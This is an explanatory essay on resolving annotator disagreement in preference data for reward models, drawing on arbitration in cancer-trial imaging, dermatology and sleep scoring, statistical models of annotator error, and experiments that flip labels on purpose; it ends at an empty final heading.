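Trials of cancer drugs provide the largest record of arbitration in medical imaging. A drug company often wants to know when a patient's tumours started growing again. The patient's doctor may know which treatment the patient is receiving, so the company sends the scans to radiologists elsewhere who don't. According to *Can we predict discordant RECIST 1.1 evaluations in double read clinical trials?*, the FDA recommended in 2004 that two radiologists read each set of scans. When they disagree, a third decides.

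Two radiologists reading the same case often disagree. Beaumont, Iannessi and colleagues (2021), in *Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR) in New Therapeutic Lung Cancer Trials*, examined six trials with 1,833 patients. For 32.9% of patients, the two radiologists disagreed about whether or when the disease had progressed. The paper cites an earlier analysis of 11 lung cancer trials, which found that 38% of cases needed arbitration.

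The arbitrators' notes also gave reasons for the disagreements. The researchers classed 74.2% of the arbitrated differences as medically justifiable and the rest as errors. For example, one radiologist might measure a lymph node at 9 millimetres and another at 11, when the threshold for calling it abnormal is 10. In such cases, arbitration gives the trial a single date, but the arbitrator is mostly choosing between two reasonable readings rather than correcting a mistake.

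In a later analysis, *What are RECIST 1.1 progressions made of?*, Beaumont, Cantini and colleagues (2026) studied 1,718 patients with follow-up scans in five lung cancer trials from the same period. The radiologists disagreed about 39.3% of the patients. After arbitration, 62.5% of the disputed patients counted as having progressed. About half of the disagreements were only about timing, and in 80% of those the radiologists were one treatment cycle apart.

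The kind of evidence also mattered. When only a new growth was in dispute, arbitrators accepted 88% of new growths in lymph nodes but 41% of those in the lungs.

The arbitrator had to accept one of the two radiologists' assessments and could not substitute a third. If one radiologist said that the disease progressed in March and the other said June, an arbitrator who thought it was April still had to pick March or June. This rule makes the work faster and the outcome easier to trace. In preference data, it would not exclude the arbitrator's own view when the only choices are response A and response B, but it could on a seven-point scale or when both responses are unacceptable.

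Arbitration also provides an ongoing check on the readers. In the six trials, arbitrators sided with individual radiologists between 28% and 78% of the time, and an unusually low rate was a reason to investigate. A developer could track this rate for preference annotators too, but should review the disputed pairs before retraining anyone, because an annotator may lose most disputes only because their tastes differ from the arbitrator's.

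### Persuasion and group pressure

Discussion could improve labels because people share evidence, or simply because they look at the case again. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) separated these explanations in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, a study of crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. One task was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place, a question with a definite answer under written guidelines. The other was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic.

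The workers first answered alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three with one dissenter and had them discuss their disagreements in a text chat under pseudonyms. Each person could then keep their answer, change it, or call the case irresolvable. Two comparison groups reconsidered their answers without a discussion, and only one of them saw how other people had voted.

On the 25 sentences with known answers, only the workers who had discussed the cases became significantly more accurate. Seeing the vote tally made no detectable difference, so a developer who shows annotators the tally and asks them to reconsider shouldn't expect the benefits of adjudication. But the comparison groups had only 26 and 24 people, so the study might have missed a small effect. The researchers also left out answers that workers changed to "irresolvable". If those were the hardest cases, leaving them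 out made discussion look more effective than it was.

Groups were less likely to agree about cases where members blamed their disagreement on personal taste, vague definitions or contradictory evidence. But members gave these reasons after the discussion, and people who have just failed to persuade each other may be quicker to call a question subjective. Overall, groups were no less likely to reach a consensus about sarcasm than about the factual sentences, so a unanimous answer isn't a sign that the question had a correct one.

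Schaekermann and colleagues also looked for groupthink, in which people give in to the majority. In groups that started split two to one, the majority's original answer prevailed about as often as it didn't. They conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink, but the evidence is weak because the test counts groups that stayed divided together with groups in which the dissenter won. Some dissenters may also have given in for the money, since workers could earn an extra 50 cents per case only if everyone chose the correct answer.

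Schaekermann (2019) describes three sleep technologists discussing how to classify recordings of sleeping patients' brain activity. In person, the discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant members or those who seemed most expert, and jokes about one another's backgrounds distracted the group. A video call had similar problems. These observations cover one panel for less than three hours, so they show that dominance or apparent expertise can sway a discussion, but not how often this happens.

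The remedy was a website where experts used pseudonyms and reviewed disputed cases one at a time. They had to cite a rule from the classification guidelines for each decision and could add a comment. Duggan and colleagues' radiologists also discussed X-rays in writing without knowing who had said what. Pseudonyms would be easy to add to any preference project, and would be even more useful when one of the annotators works for the company that wrote the guidelines.

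Expert review can leave many disagreements unresolved. Panels of three experts classified 10,349 half-minute stretches of sleep and initially disagreed on 44% of them. After each member had reviewed the disputed cases once, 37% of the disputes remained, or about 16% of all the stretches. Requiring consensus on every case would have meant continuing the discussion until someone gave way. If a project allows "unresolved" as an outcome, it can instead send those cases to an arbitrator or record the disagreement in the label.

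### Agreement after the disagreements have gone

For Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, Wang and colleagues removed disagreements instead of having annotators discuss them. They kept only the three closest answers to each pair and dropped pairs where even those spanned more than two points. The dataset's weighted kappa of 0.890 would normally indicate excellent agreement, but they calculated it after this filtering.

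To see how much of this the filter could produce on its own, suppose five annotators each pick one of the scale's six numbers (−3 to 3, without zero) at random, without reading the responses. At least three must choose the same side of zero, and any three answers on the same side are within two points of one another, so the rule against large disagreements would never remove a pair.

Before filtering, these annotators would have a kappa of zero. Keeping only the three closest answers would raise it to about 0.89 if the formula uses the distances between the numbers, or about 0.82 if it treats −1 and 1 as neighbouring steps. With only three annotators, no answer can be dropped, so the rule would discard 72% of the pairs. Kappa for the remaining pairs would be 0.83 or 0.76, respectively.

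Reward models trained on the labels from Nvidia's annotators did far better than chance on other benchmarks, so the annotators were clearly not guessing. The kappa is not evidence of this, because random answers could score about as high after the same filtering.

Kappas for unfiltered preference data are much lower. Zhang and colleagues calculated them for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with its disputed pairs restored.

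| Dataset | Which answers the kappa covers | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Original answers | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Original answers | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | After filtering | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | After filtering | 0.890 |

The filter may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks and scales also differed. MultiPref's annotators chose between two responses and could declare a tie. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other. In the two filtered datasets, annotators compared the responses directly. HelpSteer3's annotators may also have been better, or its pairs easier. Publishing the kappa of HelpSteer3's answers before filtering, and the share of answers and pairs the filter removed, would make a fair comparison possible.

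There is a practical case for removing conflicting labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text formatting. The developers found they could avoid such conflicts by first writing down what a good response to each prompt should do. This keeps the pair in the dataset and clarifies the question, but whoever writes the specification also decides whose preference counts.

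Wang and colleagues give two reasons for discarding pairs with large disagreements. The task may have been too subjective, or annotators may have missed something important. These two cases should be handled differently. If two of three annotators overlooked a bug in a program, a reward model could learn something from the pair that most people miss, and a short discussion might recover the right label.

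### Arbitrating and adjudicating preference pairs

Some builders of reward-model benchmarks now use procedures like those in medicine. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, takes the majority vote of three expert annotators. After several trial runs, its makers told the annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, which they considered a key improvement. Like the retina specialists' narrower definitions, such an instruction can prevent disagreements that would otherwise need settling.

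*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) uses arbitration to check labels for AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Two people independently choose the better attempt, and a senior annotator settles disagreements using the same rubric. Kappa was correctly measured before arbitration and ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. But AI judges had already labelled the pairs and removed those on which a second check contradicted the first, so human agreement was measured on a set that probably lacked some of the most doubtful cases.

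Two other projects use discussion. In *EditScore* (2025), two experts work on each set of five edited images and agree on a ranking. The researchers then split the rankings into 3,072 preference pairs. In *Cheems* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese reward models, two annotators work without seeing each other's answers. They then discuss discrepancies, relying on the guidelines rather than personal judgment, and pass serious disputes to project staff and eventually to the algorithm's developers.

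In Coyne's terms, the Cheems annotators are extending the designers' judgment, so the developers can reasonably make the final decision. This procedure would be the wrong way to find out what Chinese users prefer. It is also slow. Each annotator compares about 40 sets of three responses in an eight-hour day, or one set every 12 minutes, with time to look things up.

None of these projects tested whether its procedure gave better labels than a simple majority vote, and no published trial seems to have done so for preference pairs. Duggan and colleagues' design would suit such a trial. Two panels could independently label the same pairs and record their majority votes, and then each panel could discuss its own disagreements. If discussion mainly corrects mistakes, the two panels' answers should become more similar, and both should find more of the errors researchers had planted in some responses.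 If it mainly produces conformity, each panel would become unanimous without moving closer to the other.

The results of discussion would probably differ by type of disagreement, so a developer need not have annotators discuss every disputed pair. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that MultiPref has about 3,900 disputed pairs, roughly 550 of which involved an error. If three people spent ten minutes on each pair, discussing them all would take 1,950 hours of paid time, while discussing only those with errors would take about 275. Annotators could identify most of the pairs with errors by ticking a box whenever they thought a response contained a mistake.

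## Estimating annotator error and keeping uncertainty in the label

When it costs too much to have annotators discuss their answers, or no test could show who was right, a developer can still do more than count the independent answers. Statistical models can estimate how often each annotator is wrong and give more weight to the accurate ones. Other methods keep the disagreement in the label so that a reward model can learn from it.

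### Finding errors without an answer key

The best-known method for estimating annotator error began with patient records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, illustrate the method with anaesthetists who rated patients' health. The model assumes that each patient belongs to one true category. It uses a separate table of error rates for each anaesthetist, because someone might recognize nearly every healthy patient but miss a third of the sick ones.

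The algorithm starts with an initial estimate of the true answers, such as the majority vote. It compares each person's answers with that estimate to calculate their error rates, then uses the error rates to improve the estimate of the true answers. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

Suppose three annotators compare responses A and B, and either response is equally likely to be better. One annotator is right 90% of the time and says A. The other two are right 60% of the time and say B. The chance of getting these three votes is:

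If A is better: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

If B is better: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although the majority chose B. The algorithm then credits the first annotator with 0.8 of a correct answer on this pair and the others with 0.2 each. It adds up these credits over all the pairs to re-estimate each annotator's accuracy.

The algorithm can estimate the best annotator's 90% accuracy without an answer key because accurate people agree with others more often. In this example, the best annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while the other two agree with each other on only 52%. If everyone does better than chance, accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% are the only ones that produce these figures. Two annotators give only one agreement rate, which many combinations of accuracies could produce. *Empirical Study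 on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to only two AI classifiers and used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates.

The method needs a lot of overlap between annotators. Even with 1,000 shared pairs, the 52% would have a margin of error of about three points, so it could be due to chance. HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators judged, on average, at most about 32 samples each. With so little data, the usual algorithm often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as Pullin and colleagues point out. Their version starts as if each person had already rated eight cases in every category and got 60% right. Someone who then gets five out of five in one category receives an estimate of roughly 75% instead of 100%.

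### When the dissenter is right

The calculation assumes that every case has one true label and that annotators' errors are independent given that label. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for labelling training data, notes that the classic model also treats each annotator as equally accurate on all cases that share a true label.

A shared bias can reverse the results. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, and two annotators always choose it. Each is right 60% of the time, as before, and the third annotator is still right 90% of the time. The third still agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs. But the other two now always agree with each other, and the model can fit this only by treating them as perfect. It estimates their accuracy at 100% and the best annotator's at 58%.

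A legitimate minority view causes a different problem. When ten annotators compare responses that differ only in length, six might always prefer the longer one and four the shorter one. If the algorithm starts from the majority vote, it will rate the six as always right and the four as always wrong. It will then count a minority vote for one response as evidence for the other, because an annotator who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. A simple majority vote would at least count those four votes as cast.

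Medical errors also cluster on particular cases. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* compared dermatologists' diagnoses with the reference labels for images of skin lesions. Their kappa with the label was 0.61 on ordinary images but 0.08 on images that AI models consistently misclassified. The dermatologists' agreement with one another fell less, from 0.456 to 0.275, although this was measured with a different version of kappa. On the misclassified images, they apparently agreed with one another more than with the label, as they would if they shared a misconception.

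Researchers use the same model to evaluate diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. In the version in the user guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, tests replace the clinicians and each patient either has the condition or doesn't. This is a form of latent-class analysis, so called because the true class is hidden. A common criticism is that the model assumes tests make errors independently, but two tests for the same antibody may miss the same patients, and the analysis will then treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. With three yes-or-no tests, the model has seven unknowns and the data supply only seven independent figures, so none are left to check that assumption. Critics also object that the model defines "disease" as whatever hidden grouping best explains the test results, which may not be a condition a doctor would recognize.

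For preference data, a developer could check the estimates of annotator error by planting questions with known answers. If annotators whom the model rates as near perfect fail when the longer response is wrong, their ratings reflect a shared habit of choosing longer responses. This check is not available for pairs that differ only in style.

### Reliability inside a reward model

A developer can also build annotators' reliability into the Bradley-Terry formula by giving each of them an attentiveness score η, as in the earlier model of spot checks:

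P(annotator picks A) = η × P(A preferred to B) + (1 − η) / 2

Suppose the reward model scores A higher than B by 3, which means an attentive annotator should pick A 95% of the time. If a fully attentive annotator picks B, the training penalty is 3.05. If η is 0.4, the formula gives B a 32% chance and the penalty is only 1.14. The vote's effect on training shrinks even more, with the gradient on the gap between the two rewards falling from 0.95 to 0.06 in magnitude. This helps when the annotator was guessing, but it also discounts the vote of someone who noticed an error that others had missed.

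*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) applies this formula to the choices people make when a chatbot shows them two replies. Users write their own prompts, so a company can't easily plant questions or repeat pairs. Cai and Li instead propose having two different language models write the replies. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 74% of the time, someone with an attentiveness of 0.2 will prefer it about 55% of the time. An algorithm similar to Dawid and Skene's then estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices.

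The company has to know in advance how often an attentive user would pick the stronger model, which is the 74% here. A user who picks it 60% of the time could be fully attentive if that rate is 60%, or mostly guessing if it is 100%. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate the rate.

They tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. They then trained a language model directly on the choices, with and without the fifth of users the algorithm rated least attentive. The table shows how often the trained model beat the starting model. The last column gives the result if the company had known each user's true attentiveness.

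| Models that wrote the replies | Attentive users prefer the stronger model | No filter | Filter | Filter with true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering improved the win rate by one to six points across the main tests. It didn't help when the same model wrote both replies, because attentive and careless users can't be told apart in that case.

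The simulated users differed in attentiveness but not in taste, so the experiment couldn't test the method's main risk, which is that the filter removes attentive users. When everyone makes the same number of choices and the statistical model assumes one preference rate for all, the filter removes the people who chose the stronger language model least often. Some real users would be in that group because they like shorter answers or ask for things the weaker model does well. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, which would help with differences in what people ask for but not necessarily in taste.

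### Six dermatologists and a possible melanoma

Dermatologists looking at a photograph often list several possible conditions in order of likelihood. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied how to score software against such lists, using a dataset that covers 419 skin conditions.

For one image, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Four listed haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, but mostly ranked it higher. The usual scoring method gives a condition one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. If tied conditions each get the full points for their rank, haemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.33. The reference label is then "haemangioma", without any record that melanoma scored nearly as high.

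Two of the programs in the study each named three possible conditions for this image. Both lists included haemangioma, so both programs were right by the usual standard, but only program B's included melanoma. Stutz and colleagues treat the dermatologists' scores as uncertain and draw 1,000 alternative sets of scores that are plausible given the dermatologists' answers. In some of these, melanoma comes first. Program B's list contained the leading condition in 99% or 100% of the draws, depending on the statistical model, while program A's did in only 52% or 70%.

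At least a quarter of the images had substantial uncertainty about the leading condition. The programs' measured accuracy was typically higher under the usual method than when averaged over the draws, and at a medium level of trust in the dermatologists, it varied by up to about four percentage points from one draw to another. When programs had to match all of the two or three leading conditions, their scores fell sharply and their ranking changed, so a company choosing between them could pick a different one. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk made the labels more certain on average, but many images remained doubtful.

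The size of the overestimate depends on how much Stutz and colleagues trust the dermatologists. The researchers found no correct level of trust and reported results across a range. With unlimited trust, the uncertainty disappears and the scores return to the usual ones. Because the comparison has no tissue results, it can show that the usual scores implied more certainty than the dermatologists' opinions justified, but not how often the software was wrong about patients. Like Dawid and Skene, Stutz and colleagues assume that annotators err independently.

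Uncertainty in a medical image's label can come from annotators' mistakes or from a photograph that doesn't contain enough information. More or better annotators can reduce only the uncertainty caused by mistakes. Preference pairs have both problems, since annotators may overlook a bug or may not know what the user meant. The statistical models used to estimate annotator error can't separate the two, so a person would still need to look at the uncertain cases.

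*The problem with the 'truth'*, a paper on diagnosing endometriosis, proposes similar labels for cases where three radiologists interpret an ultrasound sign differently. The label would record how their opinions divide instead of forcing a consensus. This works only if the dataset keeps each person's answer. For *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), researchers wanted to compare AI models with individual dermatologists, and found 318 cases that three dermatologists had all considered gradable. But the public data didn't keep the three sets of diagnoses cleanly apart, so the researchers could reconstruct them for only 78 cases. Those 78 had more diagnoses and lower confidence than the rest, so they weren't a typical sample.

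### Reward models that predict disagreement

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed on which was better as when they agreed, even after training on every annotator's vote. In one model, which predicts scores from 1 to 5, the average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses.

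Their alternative predicts an average reward and a spread for each response. The difference in reward between two responses therefore has an average and a spread too, which the model converts into the share of annotators it expects to give each answer. A difference within half a point of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. The table shows two pairs with the same average difference, 0.5 in favour of A, but different standard deviations.

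| Predicted answer | Close pair (standard deviation 0.5) | Divisive pair (standard deviation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 2% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 48% | 19% |
| Tie | 48% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 15% |
| B much better | 0% | 16% |

Training adjusts the averages and spreads until these percentages match the annotators' answers as closely as possible. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model for HelpSteer2, whose annotators scored each response separately. This model predicts the share of annotators who would give each score from 1 to 5.

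They used the AUROC, the same measure as Krause and colleagues' AUC, to test whether the models could tell strongly divided pairs from the rest. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
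| Share giving each score | not applicable | not applicable | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best new model on each dataset improved the AUROC by about 0.16, and modelling the spread did not reduce accuracy. But a model with an AUROC of 0.615 is a weak detector. Only about 11% of MultiPref pairs were strongly divided, so the 500 test pairs probably included about 55 of them, and the score could be off by around 0.08 in either direction. A developer could use such a model to choose pairs for extra annotation, but could not rely on it alone to decide which pairs are contested.

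Zhang and colleagues tried something similar on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They read the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive. For 21 of these, some responses complied and others refused, and another eight prompts were unclear. They didn't report how often such problems occur among the other prompts, so it is hard to say how much the model helped.

A single average and spread can't describe a response that half of people love and half hate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives every possible rating its own probability, so the distribution can have two peaks. It reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. However, its training pushes the chosen response towards the highest rating and the rejected one towards the lowest. If the dataset contains only the majority's choice, the model couldn't learn from it that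 a minority disagreed, so a developer would still need the individual votes.

Robotics researchers have tried training separate reward models for different preferences. In *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared clips of simulated robots, and some may have cared more about smooth movement and others about speed. The system trains four scoring components and combines their scores, with weights that depend on the clip. It had the best average results in all three groups of tasks, though not on every task. The weights depend on the robot's behaviour and not on who is judging it, so two people with opposite tastes still get the same final reward.

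### Learning how strong a preference is

Annotators often say how much better a response is, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry model uses only which response won. Some developers, including Meta for Llama 2, have required larger reward gaps for stronger preferences and chosen the sizes by hand. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn the cut-offs between ratings from the data. If "slightly better" began at a cut-off of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3, a reward gap of 2 would give those ratings probabilities of 20%, 35% and 27%.

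The best version made 282 errors on a benchmark, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The average gap in reward when the wrong response scored higher also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5. This drop probably overstates the improvement, because training penalizes large cut-offs, which tends to keep all of the model's rewards small, even on pairs it gets right. Dividing each model's average gap on the pairs it gets wrong by its typical gap on the pairs it gets right would make a fairer comparison.

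The results were mixed against other methods that use the strength of preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, and their best version had the highest average in seven of the 12 comparisons.

Learned cut-offs can also adjust to shifts in the labels. When the researchers shifted the training labels by one level, the cut-offs moved too, so performance barely changed. With a dataset like HelpSteer3, whose two vendors used the scale differently, a developer could learn separate cut-offs for each vendor, so that "better" from one and "slightly better" from the other might imply the same reward gap.

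In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) compared several signs of a strong preference in MultiPref. Their method ranks pairs by preference strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps in reward. When they measured strength by how many of the four annotators agreed, accuracy on a separate benchmark was 3.0 points higher than with Bradley-Terry. Using annotators' own ratings of a preference as slight or clear instead gave a gain of 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time didn't help, perhaps because annotators were also filling in other fields.

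The reward model trained with agreement as the signal matched Bradley-Terry's performance on that benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs. That saving wouldn't justify paying for four votes per pair instead of one, but it is a good reason to use votes that a developer already has. Many public datasets discard the size of the majority, which was the most useful measure of strength in this experiment.

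### What the language model learns to produce

Suppose ten annotators compare two equally accurate answers, and six prefer the detailed one while four prefer the brief one. Estimating annotator error would give a language model different incentives than keeping the uncertainty in the label.

| Method | Result of the six-to-four split | What the language model gains by writing |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Detailed answer wins | Detailed answers, as if everyone preferred them |
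| Every vote in a Bradley-Terry model | Reward gap of about 0.4, if the model fits this pair exactly | Detailed answers, but only slightly |
| Weighting by estimated accuracy | Usually a more confident win for the detailed answer, if the four dissent consistently | Detailed answers, as if the minority were mistaken |
| Preference strength, measured by agreement | Small reward gap | Detailed answers, but only slightly |
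| Average and spread | Small average gap and a wide spread | Whatever the developer decides to do with the spread |

The reinforcement-learning algorithm needs a single number, so a developer who keeps the spread must decide how to use it. Ignoring it leaves only the ordinary average. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs or treating them separately during training, but they didn't train a language model to test the effect. Kaufmann and colleagues and Afsharrad and colleagues didn't either.

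One option would be to subtract part of the spread in ratings from the reward. Suppose one answer has an average rating of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and a more distinctive one has an average of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Subtracting half the standard deviation gives 3.85 and 3.55, so the language model would learn to write the less divisive answer. That might suit advice about a sensitive subject, but it could make poems bland. If people disagree only because one of them spotted a dangerous dose, the developer should correct the label rather than optimize the average or the spread.

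## How label errors reach the reward model

Careful labels cost more than careless ones, so a developer needs to know how much harm wrong labels do. That depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether the mistakes are consistent. With enough training pairs, a reward model can average out scattered mistakes, but it learns consistent ones as if they were preferences.

### Random flips

Suppose careful readers choose response A over response B with probability p, and a fraction f of the labels, scattered at random, record the opposite choice. A label for A is then either a correct record of a choice for A or a flipped record of a choice for B:

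observed share for A = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − 2f)p

If the true share of preferences for response A, p, is 0.9 and the share of labels flipped, f, is 0.2, the observed share is 0.74. The Bradley-Terry gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Response A still scores higher, as the better response always does when f is below one half.

Label errors shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. With 20% of labels flipped at random, a gap of 0.41 falls to 0.24, a gap of 4.60 falls to 1.35, and no gap can exceed 1.39. If careful readers prefer a correct answer to a clumsy one 90% of the time, and prefer it to one with a fatal dose 99% of the time, a reward model trained on the flipped labels will penalize the fatal dose only slightly more than the clumsiness.

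Shrinkage in the gaps between reward scores is harder to undo when it is uneven. If every gap shrank by half, the damage would be small. The same response in a set would still score highest, and the developer could compensate in reinforcement learning by halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Flips also raise the number of pairs a developer needs. For close pairs, the increase is a factor of about 1/(1 − 2f)², where f is the fraction of labels flipped. This factor is 2.8 at 20% flips, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. If pairs are cheap, buying more of them can cost less than preventing the flips.

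### Errors with a pattern

Suppose one pair in ten sets a confident false answer against a cautious correct one. Annotators choose the false answer in 70% of these pairs and judge every other pair correctly. Only 7% of the labels are wrong, but the reward model learns to score the confident false answers higher than the cautious correct ones by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

More data of the same kind makes this worse. The margin of error on the 70% figure falls from nine points with 100 such pairs to less than one with 10,000, so the reward model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Training then rewards the language model for confident falsehoods, which could appear in far more than a tenth of its answers even if only a tenth of the pairs have the problem. A dataset with 7% wrong labels can therefore be more harmful than one with 20%.

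| Error | What the reward model learns | Do more pairs help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking at random | The right order, with smaller gaps | Yes | Removing careless annotators |
| Guessing on close pairs | Little about small differences | Yes | Several labels for each close pair |
| Favouring the first response shown | The right order, if the display order is random | Yes | Randomizing the order |
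| Believing confident falsehoods | To reward them | No | Annotators who can check the facts |
| Choosing the longer answer without reading | To reward length | No | Planted pairs in which the longer answer is wrong |

### What happens when researchers flip labels

Several researchers have corrupted labels on purpose. Shen, Sharma and Qin (*Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 2024) flipped labels in four public datasets. Wu (*Aligning to Illusions*, 2026) did the same in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Afsharrad and colleagues replaced labels with random ones. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, 2026) used a large reward model as the annotator, so they knew which response it scored higher. Yu (*Ordinal Credit Assignment*, 2026) worked on control tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft, where the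 controller learned from comparisons without a reward model.

| Study | Model and data | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 350 million to 7 billion parameters, four datasets | 30% random flips | Models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy |
| Wu | 86 million and 2 billion parameters, HH-RLHF | 0% to 50% random flips | Average reward gap halved at 16% and 33% flips |
| Wu | Same | 30% flips, all on the closest pairs | Signal almost destroyed |
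| Afsharrad and colleagues | Reward model trained on graded preferences | Half the labels random | Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 84.3% to 75.7% |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, up to 300,000 simulated comparisons | 33.6% of labels flipped, mostly on close pairs | Gains kept growing with more data |
| Yu | Simulated lander | 25% independent flips | Score fell from 262 to 70 |
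| Yu | Same | About 25% flips, near ties only | Score fell from 262 to 258 |

Reward models generally tolerate random label flips well. Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as flips increased, as the formula implies. In Wu's experiment, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who tracks accuracy alone might never notice the flips.

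The percentages in the first row make the models look better than they are, because guessing gets half of the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, guessing would still reach 71% of that. The 79% for a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF could therefore mean that the model lost most of what it had learned.

Real models also depart from the formula. It predicts that any gap will halve by the time 25% of labels are flipped, but the gaps in Wu's larger model did not halve until 33% were flipped, perhaps because the model had never fully fitted the original gaps. When half the labels were flipped, leaving no information about preferences, the smaller model's scores had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, up from 0.16 with the original labels. Random noise can thus leave a reward model with a systematic bias, because the model's own tendencies affect its scores more as the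 labels become less informative.

The 33.6% label noise in Aouad and colleagues' study is the mildest kind. They drew each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes flips common on close pairs and rare on clear ones, as the reward model's training assumes. They predicted that the best achievable gain in reward would grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it. These percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how much the noise reduced the reward.

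The lander's collapse shows that errors which cancel on average can still do harm. Yu calculates that independently flipping 25% of the labels halves the expected size of each learning step without reducing its random variation. The controller learns from groups of only eight attempts, so it probably acts on many errors before they cancel out. Adding a second model, which predicted the winner from the two landers' current situations, removed some of the other variation. The score with flips was then 259, the same as without them.

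All of these errors are simulated, and real errors may follow patterns that random flips don't. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used AI-labelled dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

Asking annotators to explain their choices may not catch label errors. Wu had 50 people compare responses and then, on some pairs, showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice the switch in 91% of 200 cases, and some praised the rejected response for details it contained. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that the label records what the person chose, though this doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices were wrong.

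### Mistakes on close pairs

Wu and Yu seem to disagree about close pairs. Flipping labels near ties barely affected the lander, but flipping the labels of the closest 30% of pairs nearly ruined the reward models. Flipping the clearest 30% left the reward models' signal largely intact.

The experiments simulate different mistakes. Yu's theory assumes that fewer than half of the labels are wrong even on the closest pairs, as would happen if annotators couldn't tell the two responses apart. Wu reversed the labels on the closest pairs, which consistently trains the model to get small differences wrong. Annotators could produce this kind of error if they shared a bias that decided close calls, such as a liking for bullet points.

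*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference hurt the reward model, and that flipping their labels improved it. This fits with Wu's result if most of the original labels on those pairs were wrong, whereas most of the labels on Wu's closest pairs were right. A developer would have to relabel a sample of their own weak pairs to find out whether most of the labels are wrong.

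Guesses on close pairs are harmless only if there are enough clear pairs to learn from. In another experiment, Yu replaced the simulated labels with labels from a real AI judge. Early in training, almost every comparison was between two crashes, and when the crashes were similarly bad, the judge was right only 53% of the time. Controllers trained on the judge's labels landed in 27% of attempts, compared with 92% for those trained on error-free comparisons. Preference data could have the same problem if one strong language model writes both responses and most pairs are close.

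### Does the trained model improve?

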